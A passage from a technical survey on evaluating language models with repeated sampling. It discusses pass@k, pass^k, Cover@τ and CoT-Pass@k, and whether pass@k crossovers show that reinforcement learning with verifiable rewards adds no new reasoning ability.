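| 2 | 36.0% | 48.0% | +12.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.6% | +0.8 |
| 4 | 59.0% | 49.9% | −9.1 |
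| 8 | 83.2% | 50.0% | −33.2 |
| 16 | 97.2% | 50.0% | −47.2 |

In a crossover, the fine-tuned model leads at small *k* and the base model leads at large *k*. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. With one attempt, raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 adds as much to the score as raising it from 0 to 0.1. With many attempts, a model that solves a problem 80% of the time is already almost certain to solve it at least once, so raising *p* further adds almost nothing, while even a small chance of solving a new problem adds a lot. A small rise in *p* raises pass@k by about *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ times that rise. At *k* = 10, this factor is about 3.9 for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, and less than a millionth for one it solves 86% of the time.

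The gain can also grow with *k*. Chen and colleagues made a second model, Codex-S, by fine-tuning Codex further with supervised training on correct stand-alone functions. Averaged over model sizes, Codex-S scored 6.5 points higher than Codex in pass@1 and 15.1 higher in pass@100. Training would have this effect if it raised a small chance of success on many hard problems. For example, raising *p* from 2% to 4% on every problem adds 2 points at *k* = 1 and 11.6 at *k* = 100.

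Extra attempts can also hide a format gain. Before fine-tuning, Chang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11.1% under strict scoring. If each attempt had an 11.1% chance of passing on every problem, the model's strict pass@16 would already be 85%.

Some developers train models to maximise pass@k directly. This can lower pass@1 because it puts so much weight on problems the model rarely solves. Barakat and colleagues illustrate this with one easy and one hard problem that look alike to the model but have opposite answers. A single training step raised pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowered pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46. They found the same conflict in two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on competition mathematics, but they calculated only the direction of the update, using only problems that the models solved very often or very rarely. The drops in pass@1 they cite from actual training come from earlier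 work on code generation.

### Guessing on tasks with few possible answers

A model that picks at random among *m* possible answers has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ᵏ. A score is meaningful only if it exceeds this baseline, which rises quickly as *k* increases.

| Possible answers | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 16 | *k* = 128 | *k* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
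| 4 | 25.0% | 68.4% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 12.7% | 41.9% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 12.0% | 64.1% |

The last row fits AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and never varies its answers scores 80% at any *k*. Random guessing scores about 99% at *k* = 16, so fine-tuning that turned a random guesser into this model would appear as a 19-point loss. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits *k* to 32 on the grounds that larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer.

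Numeric answers don't always avoid the problem. In an earlier paper also called *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems, to test Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and several models trained from it by RLVR. The test set has only 30 distinct answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model solved every problem at least once.

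Drawing at random from those 30 values would reach 99% in 136 attempts. The model may not have been guessing, since a model that reasoned its way to the answer in 1% of its attempts would also be almost certain to succeed within 8,192. But guessing and reasoning would both produce a score of 100%, so that score is no evidence that the base model can do the mathematics.

### Cover@τ and the reliability of a gain

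Several other metrics use the same repeated samples to answer different questions. The table applies them to the two models in the example above.

| Metric | Question it answers | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@4 | How often does at least one of four attempts succeed? | 59.0% | 49.9% |
| Cover@0.2 | How many problems does the model solve at least 20% of the time? | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | How many does it solve at least 80% of the time? | 0% | 50% |
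| Pass^4 | How often do all four attempts succeed? | 0.2% | 20.5% |
| Majority vote | How often is the most common of many answers correct? | 0% to 100% | 50% |

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over thresholds from 0 to 1, with weights *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At *k* = 1 every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. In the example, this area is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for the base model and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the fine-tuned one. As *k* grows, the weight shifts towards the lowest thresholds. At *k* = 100 the average threshold is about 1%, so pass@100 is close to the share of problems a model solves at least occasionally.

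To see whether this affects the ranking of training methods, Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five forms of RLVR on two kinds of algebra problem from a generated collection called Reasoning Gym. They then tested the models on a third kind, integration. The table gives the gains, in points, over the base model.

| Training method | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
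| GRPO | 10.0 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| KL-Cov | 8.9 | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| PPO | 8.3 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| GSPO | 6.5 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | −5.7 | −4.0 | −5.7 |

GRPO, a widely used method, has the largest gain in pass@1 and in Cover@0.2. At the 80% threshold it falls to third place, more than 7 points behind KL-Cov, a method that tries to stop the model's outputs from becoming too uniform. A developer who needs dependable answers would choose a different method from one who looks only at pass@1. On five OMEGA tasks, however, KL-Cov comes first by all three measures.

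On harder OMEGA probability problems that differed from the training problems, the base model was well ahead of the RLVR models in pass@k at large *k* and in Cover@τ at thresholds below 1%. Its coverage had dropped sharply by a threshold of 2.5%. Most of its apparent advantage came from problems it solved in fewer than 1 in 40 attempts.

The full curve is a better guide than the score at any single threshold. At τ = 0.8, for example, an improvement from 0.79 to 0.81 adds a whole problem to the score, while an improvement from 0.2 to 0.7 adds nothing.

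Cover@τ also doesn't detect a fixed preference for one option on multiple-choice tests, since a model that always answers "A" is perfectly consistent and is right on about a quarter of the questions. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) vary the options instead of sampling the same question repeatedly. They reorder the options, remove some of the wrong ones or replace them with "none of the above", and give credit only if the model is right in at least a chosen share of the versions. On medical questions with 26 versions each, requiring GPT-4o to be right on every version lowered its accuracy by at least 10 points.

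### Pass^k

Pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts at a problem succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k equals *p*ᵏ. Given *c* successes in *n* attempts, the unbiased estimator is C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*), so eight successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%.

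This is the formula for exact match on long answers, with attempts in place of steps, so the gain in points is again largest at a middle value of *k*.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5% and a pass^20 (the share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts) of 47.5%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so it must complete a large share of the tasks almost every time. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.7%. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. It trailed Opus 5 by 14.8 points in pass@1 and 36.6 points in pass^20.

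Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the Qwen model by reinforcement learning on other tasks of this kind, which raised its pass@1 by 9.1 points, to 60.8%. A gain of that size could come from occasional success on many new tasks or from steadier success on tasks the model already completed most of the time. Only steadier success would be of much use to a business, and pass@1 does not show which one occurred.

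### CoT-Pass@k

None of these metrics accounts for how the model reached its answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, and pass@k still counts those answers as correct. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. A language model judges the reasoning. CoT-Pass@k uses the same estimator as pass@k, but *c* is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions. If 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer and the judge approves the reasoning in one of those 4, pass@5 is 97.6% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

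The metric is only as reliable as its judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways and gave them to three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used.

| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
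| Final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer wrong throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The percentages show the share of solutions each judge accepted. Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge's acceptance rate. The two larger judges accepted far fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong, but the drop was smaller when the same wrong value also appeared in the reasoning. This suggests that they were mostly checking whether the answer matched the reasoning. The researchers did not check whether later steps depended on the altered numbers, so some of the changes may have been harmless. This caveat does not apply to the last row, where the answer itself is wrong.

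Pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but by only 4.1 points for newer ones. Since the judges missed deliberate errors, the small difference for newer models is weak evidence that their reasoning is sound.

### When many attempts are realistic

Pass@k matches what a user receives only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of choosing the best of *k* samples with an oracle that knows the tests in advance.

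Programming sometimes comes close to this, because problem statements often include a few sample inputs and outputs. On the introductory problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, single attempts by Codex were correct 4.1% of the time, while at least one of 1,000 attempts was correct on 25.0% of the problems. Chen and colleagues then discarded every program that failed the three samples in the problem statement. A single program drawn from the rest was correct 22.8% of the time, so this filter kept about nine tenths of the gain from the extra attempts. Formal proof comes even closer, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs. One success in thousands of attempts is therefore enough, provided the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

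A checker that makes mistakes is less useful when correct answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model is right in 20% of its attempts, 83% of the accepted answers are correct, but if it is right in only 1%, that share falls to 17%. A gain or loss at very large *k* comes largely from problems the model rarely gets right, where most of the answers an ordinary checker accepts would be wrong.

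Without a checker, the usual method is majority vote, which takes the most common answer. Whether it works depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The base model in the example answers each problem correctly 20% of the time. If its wrong answers are scattered over many values, the correct answer is the most common, and a vote over enough samples solves every problem. But if one wrong answer to each problem comes up 30% of the time, that answer wins the vote and no problem is solved. Dragoi and colleagues point out that majority vote is equivalent to Cover@0.5 under a stricter rule that requires more than half of the samples to agree.

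Voting usually achieves little of the gain measured by pass@k. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of competition mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. When the final answer was chosen by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the largest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) also reports large gaps between pass@16 and majority vote for three models. A learned selection method closed 29% of the gap on one set of hard problems and 13% on another.

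Time and money also limit the number of attempts. A coding agent may make dozens of tool calls in each run, and Jiang and colleagues observe that an engineer runs it once and needs it to work, rather than running it fifty times and picking the best result. Some attempts can't be repeated. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt, which keeps the attempts independent, as pass@k requires. A company whose agent has refunded the wrong customer can't return to the same starting point, so pass@1 and pass^k are the relevant measures of a gain for such work.

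## Whether the pass@k crossover shows that training adds nothing new

Researchers often take a crossover as evidence that RLVR teaches a model nothing new. The best-known version of this argument comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- With one attempt per problem, the trained models beat their base models.
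- With many attempts, the base models beat the trained models.
- The problems a model solves at least once in many attempts are the problems it is able to solve.
- Therefore RLVR makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, but doesn't enable it to solve new problems.

The study compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions trained with GRPO. The six mathematics tests included GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the largest base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. Results were similar on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images.

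Two further comparisons support the conclusion more directly. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its RLVR-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On two AIME problems, the base model also assigned the trained model's answers probabilities as high as those of its own more likely answers. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the worked solutions of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 performed much better than its base model even at large *k*. Yue and colleagues therefore conclude that imitating a stronger model can add abilities and that current RLVR doesn't.

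Some of their own results don't show a crossover. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six forms of RLVR and gave each model 256 attempts per problem. All six trained models scored higher than the base model on MATH-500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The model trained with Reinforce++ also scored about half a point higher than the base model on both sets of problems from Omni-MATH, a harder collection.

### Whether the curves really cross

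Two pass@k curves can cross by chance. Error bars on each point aren't enough to rule this out, because a crossover involves at least two values of *k* at once, and scores at neighbouring values come from the same answers. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tests the whole curve instead.

For each problem, Yang subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's, then averages the differences over the problems to get a curve across values of *k*. To estimate how much this curve depends on the choice of problems, Yang recomputes it 4,000 times, each time giving each problem a new random weight that is the same at every *k*. This produces a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. Yang certifies a crossover only if the band is entirely above zero at some *k* and entirely below zero at a larger one.

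Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR models, with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, met the criterion. Its band dropped below zero only from *k* = 114, by less than a tenth of a point, and the result did not hold after correcting for multiple tests. Four of the nine were the GRPO models that Yue and colleagues had used. For all four, the curves visibly cross between *k* = 25 and *k* = 74, but three of the crossings could be noise.

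This weakens Yue and colleagues' evidence but does not refute it. Yang used different problems, half from MATH-500 and half from the training data of another RLVR model, DeepScaleR. The test can also miss real crossovers. One of the nine models was ProRL, which its developers trained for an unusually long time. Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each would certify a crossover of the size seen in ProRL only 14% of the time.

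Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. Each model had 128 attempts per problem and about 32,000 tokens per attempt. In the table, "lost" problems are those that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did, and "newly solved" problems are the reverse. The counts of newly solved problems are calculated from Yang's other figures.

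| Trained model | Gain at *k* = 1 | Gain at *k* = 128 | Problems lost | Newly solved | Crossover certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 | no |

DeepScaleR first falls behind its base model between *k* = 11 and *k* = 61, and ProRL between *k* = 12 and *k* = 63. These crossovers are real, but both models are small, and the test does not support a loss for either 7-billion-parameter model.

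### Token limits, temperature and model size

The limit on answer length can determine whether a crossover appears. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits.

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Gain at *k* = 1 | Gain at the largest *k* tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (*k* = 64) | no crossing |
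| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (*k* = 256) | visible but not certified |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (*k* = 64) | certified |

The base model writes longer answers, so a tight token limit lowers its score more. At 8,000 tokens, much of DeepScaleR's lead came from finishing more of its answers within the limit, and the limit hid the base model's advantage at large *k*. A limit can also put the trained model at a disadvantage. On programming problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their base model at *k* = 1 with 8,000 tokens. With 2,000 tokens, they hit the limit more often than the base model did and scored lower at every *k* up to 64.

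Cut-off answers can't explain the crossings in the Qwen2.5 models that Yue and colleagues used, since fewer than 2% of those models' answers reached an 8,000-token limit in Yang's tests. But cut-off answers are a serious problem for comparisons between models that reason at length, and a published curve is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the token limit and the share of answers that hit it.

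Sampling temperature also affects the comparison. Yue and colleagues sampled from both models at 0.6, because the base model's scores dropped above 1.0 while the trained model's hardly changed. At the same temperature, a model trained with RLVR usually produces less varied output than its base model. To check whether this caused the crossover, they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large *k*, so lower variety explains only part of the gap.

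In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on six kinds of reasoning task. They report that how the pass@k curves of base and trained models compare depends on the task, model size, temperature and top-p, a setting that excludes improbable tokens from sampling. Zebra puzzles are logic puzzles that probably appear less often in pretraining data than mathematics does, and both trained models solved some that their base models could not.

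Yang's results also differ by model size, with crossovers at 1.5 billion parameters and none at 7 billion. This is only weak evidence that size causes the difference, because the four models also had different developers, training data and training lengths.

### Whether success in many attempts means ability

The third premise is that one success in hundreds of attempts proves a model can solve a problem. One objection is that the model may have guessed the answer. Guessing random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would match about 19 of the 30 AIME answers within 1,024 attempts per problem.

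Yue and colleagues anticipated this. They removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, and the pass@k curves for the other 18 looked much the same. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23. On AIME, the base model produced one for 5 of 6 problems, not counting an unclear case, and the trained model did so for 4.

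These checks make pure guessing unlikely, but they cover few AIME problems, and the standard was not strict. The paper prints one of the base model's AIME solutions as a correct example, although it contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later uses 805 where the correct total is 905. The errors cancel, and the model gets the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so whether this counts as solving the problem depends on the purpose of the test.

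Wen and colleagues reached a different result with CoT-Pass@k, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model trained from it. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times and counted the verdicts in three ways, requiring at least one approval, a majority, or unanimous approval. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one or passed it. Under CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

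The advantage was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found solutions that the judge accepted, and absent on Minerva. The judge is also unreliable. Taşaltı and colleagues found that it accepted most solutions whose final answers they had changed to wrong ones. Errors that affected both models equally wouldn't create a lead for one of them. But Wen and colleagues define correct reasoning as accurate *and complete*, so the judge may reject a base model's solution for skipping steps that the trained model has learned to write out. Some of the trained model's lead could therefore come from showing more steps rather than from reasoning better.

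Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that rewarding correct answers promotes correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and *s* the current share of solutions with sound reasoning. GRPO compares the reward for each solution with the average for its group. The expected advantage of a sound solution is then proportional to

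(1 − *s*)(α − β),

which is positive whenever sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. Training therefore makes sound solutions more common on the training problems.

This argument doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues. A model that goes from reasoning soundly in 5% of its attempts to 60% has become more reliable, which is what they say RLVR achieves. If the model never produces sound reasoning on a problem, training has none to reward. RLVR also leaves many reasoning errors uncorrected. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial share of those solutions.

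### Problems that lock onto one wrong answer

Yang found that RLVR can have opposite effects on problems that were equally hard for the model before training. This differs from a common explanation of crossovers, that RLVR makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder. ProRL's base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model succeeded in 105 attempts at one and none at the other. The result was the same in each half of the attempts, so luck in sampling doesn't explain it. In all 20 of Yang's comparisons, problems with the same success rate before training had such different rates afterward that no single rule could link the old rates to the new ones.

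Such a split can lower pass@k at large *k* while pass@1 rises, as in the earlier example, where the model came to solve half of the problems 80% of the time and never solved the other half.

Hard problems in Yang's data often split in this way. The base model solved 27 of the competition problems exactly once in 128 attempts. After training, DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these and ProRL never solved 44%, but on the ones they still solved, the median success rate was seven times as high as before. Yang concludes that success rates on hard problems improve on average. The very hardest problems are a partial exception, because their average success rate falls slightly when the trained models no longer solve some of them.

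The losses come from problems that the base model solved and the trained model never did, which Yang calls locked. They make up 3.1% of the competition problems for DeepScaleR and ProRL, and about 2% in other runs. Removing them turns these two models' losses of about 2 points at *k* = 128 into gains of about 1 point. This result is less informative than it looks, because a trained model can't trail the base model at *k* = 128 once every problem it lost is removed. Some problems are also locked by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time, even without any training.

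The trained models' answers are better evidence. On the locked problems, more than 99% of answers ended normally with a boxed result, and Yang found no correct answer that the scorer had missed. A single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of responses, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that had not locked. In half the cases, it had also been the base model's most common wrong answer. In an earlier test of ProRL with the 16,000-token limit, 13 of 22 locked problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

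When Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model, it reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts. On one geometry problem, ProRL's output identified the overlap that the correct solution depends on, then questioned that deduction and returned to the simpler wrong answer. The correct answer is 179/250, but ProRL gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts.

Yang suggests that the cause is how the base model's errors are distributed. If most of its errors on a problem are the same wrong answer, training that favors already probable outputs can make that answer more probable. If the errors are scattered, no single wrong answer gains as much probability. This explanation fits the repeated wrong answers, but Yang did not test it by changing the distribution of errors before training.

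### Liu's theorem

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that losses on some problems are the unavoidable price of a gain in pass@1. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model chooses at random among several solution strategies, with the same probabilities for every problem. Each strategy has a fixed success rate on each problem. The model's success rate on problem *x* is therefore

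*pₓ* = Σ *wⱼqₓⱼ*,

where *wⱼ* is the share of attempts that use strategy *j* and *qₓⱼ* is that strategy's success rate on the problem. Training changes only the shares, in favour of the strategies with the highest average success.

The theorem assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Since the strategies' shares add up to one, raising one share lowers another, and the success rate falls on the problems that only the shrinking strategy can solve. Every gain in pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

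A crossover requires the further assumption that the problems hardest for the base model can be solved only by strategies whose average success rate is below the base model's pass@1. Training then makes the model use those strategies less often, so the base model must have the higher pass@*k* once *k* is large enough.

For example, suppose strategy A solves each of the first two of three problems in 80% of attempts and never solves the third, while strategy B solves only the third, also in 80% of attempts.

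| Share of attempts | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 60% A, 40% B | 48.0% | 48.0% | 32.0% | 42.7% | 99.9% |
| After: 99% A, 1% B | 79.2% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Liu shows that it doesn't necessarily hold just because each strategy is the best one for some problem. If another strategy is nearly as good on those problems and better elsewhere, training can shift attempts to it without any loss. Liu proves a version that lets other strategies succeed occasionally on a specialist's problems, provided they do so far less often than the specialist.

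Fixing the success rates is a stronger restriction, because it means training cannot improve how well a strategy is executed, combine two strategies or create a new one. Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but the model excludes most of the ways reinforcement might widen it.

Liu did not train any language models. The main empirical example uses published GRPO results for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, where the trained model leads the base model by 14.9 points at *k* = 1 but trails it by 0.8 points at *k* = 256. Yue and colleagues report the same two figures for the same base model and method, so this example may not be independent evidence.

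Liu's and Yang's accounts are partly compatible. Shared strategies would explain Yang's point that two problems of equal difficulty respond very differently to training. But the accounts differ on whether the loss is inevitable. Yang attributes a crossover to particular models, training methods and test conditions, while Liu holds that any gain necessarily brings some loss, which causes a crossover if it reaches the hardest problems. AceReason gained 5.3 points at *k* = 1 with no crossover up to *k* = 128. This is consistent with Liu's theory, because AceReason did lose 14 problems and the assumption about the hardest problems may not hold for it. But Liu's diagnostic uses only success rates, so it can't show whether a real model has the kind of strategies the theory requires.

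Liu and Yang also differ on what happens to hard problems. Where Liu's theorem forces a crossover, training makes the hardest problems harder. In Yang's data, training makes some hard problems much easier, but the trained model stops solving others. Liu takes the single crossing on Omni-MATH as an example of training that keeps problems in the same order of difficulty, but a single crossing is also possible when the order changes, as it did in Yang's tests.

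### Longer training, tool use and supervised fine-tuning

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short or too narrow. ProRL's developers trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks and reported that this expanded what the model could solve. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers also acknowledged losses in pass@k. ProRL has one of the two certified crossovers on Yang's competition problems, so long training did not prevent a crossover in mathematics. Those problems don't test the other kinds of tasks ProRL was trained on.

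Longer training can further reduce pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues followed one GRPO run on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems. On separate problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 10.2% before training to 25.1%, 27.1% and 28.3% after 150, 300 and 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, 66.6% and 63.9% at the same steps. Their set of training problems was much narrower than ProRL's, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

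When a model can use tools, training may add something that repeated sampling can't. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, propose PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to *T* searches. Their main test uses questions that normally require two dependent searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 questions of this kind and 100 that need two independent searches, then tested it on 100 new questions that need dependent searches.

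With one attempt and up to five searches, the trained model scored 33.5% and the base model 36.3%. With 64 attempts, the trained model scored 81% and the base model 77%. This reverses the usual crossover, and Zhai and colleagues present it as evidence that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do.

The evidence is thin, because the trained model solved five questions that the base model did not and lost one. Six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. A version saved 150 training steps earlier scored 78%, only one point above the base model. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't show that the base model could not solve it. Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the training as shifting probability among strategies the base model already had. Neither model benefited much from searches after the second, so the training did not teach the model to use longer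 chains of searches.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions lowered the score with 64 attempts to 73%. Yang found the opposite in mathematics. Yang trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four with GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning, and tested them on 3,000 new problems. To measure pass@k up to *k* = 4,096, Yang drew another 4,096 answers from each model for each of the 700 hardest problems.

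All four GRPO models fell behind the base model between *k* = 178 and *k* = 234, and at *k* = 4,096 they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The test confirmed a crossover for only one of the four, and at *k* = 4,096 the uncertainty band for each model's difference from the base model included zero. The SFT model gained less at *k* = 1 (12 points, against 23 for one of the GRPO models), but it stayed ahead of the base model at every *k*. At *k* = 4,096 it led by 24 problems, and its band was entirely above zero.

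This doesn't show that SFT is generally better than RLVR at adding abilities. Yang's SFT model learned from 1,405 reference solutions, which may contain steps that the base model would rarely write. The GRPO models received only rewards for their own answers. The runs were also short, at 100 to 132 updates. Zhai and colleagues built their supervised examples from a fixed template, which gave the model less to learn from.

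In both studies, the method that left the model's outputs less varied did worse at large *k*. In Yang's runs, the average number of different answers per problem fell from 18.2 to about 4 with GRPO and to 8.6 with SFT. In the search study, the number of different search sequences per question fell from 40.1 to 14.7 with SFT and rose to 45.5 with GRPO. Variety doesn't fully explain this, though, because Yang's SFT model beat a base model whose answers were more varied.

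### What a crossover supports

A certified crossover shows that the trained model solves fewer problems than its base model within some number of attempts, at the token limit and temperature tested. Training must therefore have made at least some problems harder for the model to solve. Knowing this is useful to anyone who can run many attempts and recognise a correct answer.

The gap between the two pass@*k* curves reflects problems lost minus problems newly solved, so the crossover doesn't show that training added nothing. At *k* = 128, DeepScaleR had lost 33 problems that the base model solved and newly solved 12, a net loss of 21. The gap would be the same if it had lost 21 and newly solved none, or lost 121 and newly solved 100. Only a model that newly solved none would fit the claim that RLVR adds nothing.

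The lack of a crossover doesn't prove that training added something, either. AceReason solved 22 problems that its base model had failed 128 times, but the base model might have solved some of them with a few hundred more attempts. A training method that made a model more reliable without making it unable to solve any problem it could solve before would also produce no crossover, even if it taught the model nothing new.

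The most relevant evidence from Yue and colleagues is therefore their comparison of individual problems, not the crossover. The trained model solved no AIME problem that its base model had not, but this comparison covers only 30 problems and one pair of models. Among the roughly 50 programming problems for which they list results, the trained model solved one that the base model had not.

A proper test of the claim would take the problems the model solves only after training and check how often the base model can solve them with sound reasoning when given more attempts. The existing tests also cover only models with up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities to much larger ones.

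## When a gain can be told from noise

A model's score changes when it answers the same questions again, and it would also change on new questions of the same kind. A gain is evidence of improvement only if it is large compared with this random variation. The standard error measures the variation as the typical distance between the measured gain and the average gain over endless repetitions of the test. A metric's sensitivity to a change is the true gain on that metric divided by this standard error. By convention, a measured gain is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. When nothing has changed, chance produces a gain or loss that large 5% of the time.

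The same training run can produce a statistically significant gain under one metric but not under another. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, analysed the Qwen3.8-27B model that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned on business tasks. The 9.1-point gain in pass@1 was significant; the pass rate rose on 291 of the 507 tasks and fell on 126. For pass@5 and pass@20, the 95% intervals for the gain included zero. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. The results fit that conclusion, but pass@20 had little room to rise because the base model had already solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts.

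### Standard errors of accuracy and balanced accuracy

If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right,

standard error of accuracy = √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*].

Balanced accuracy averages two rates, each with its own error. With *n*₊ "yes" items and *n*₋ "no" items,

standard error of balanced accuracy = ½ √[TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ *n*₊ + TNR(1 − TNR) ÷ *n*₋].

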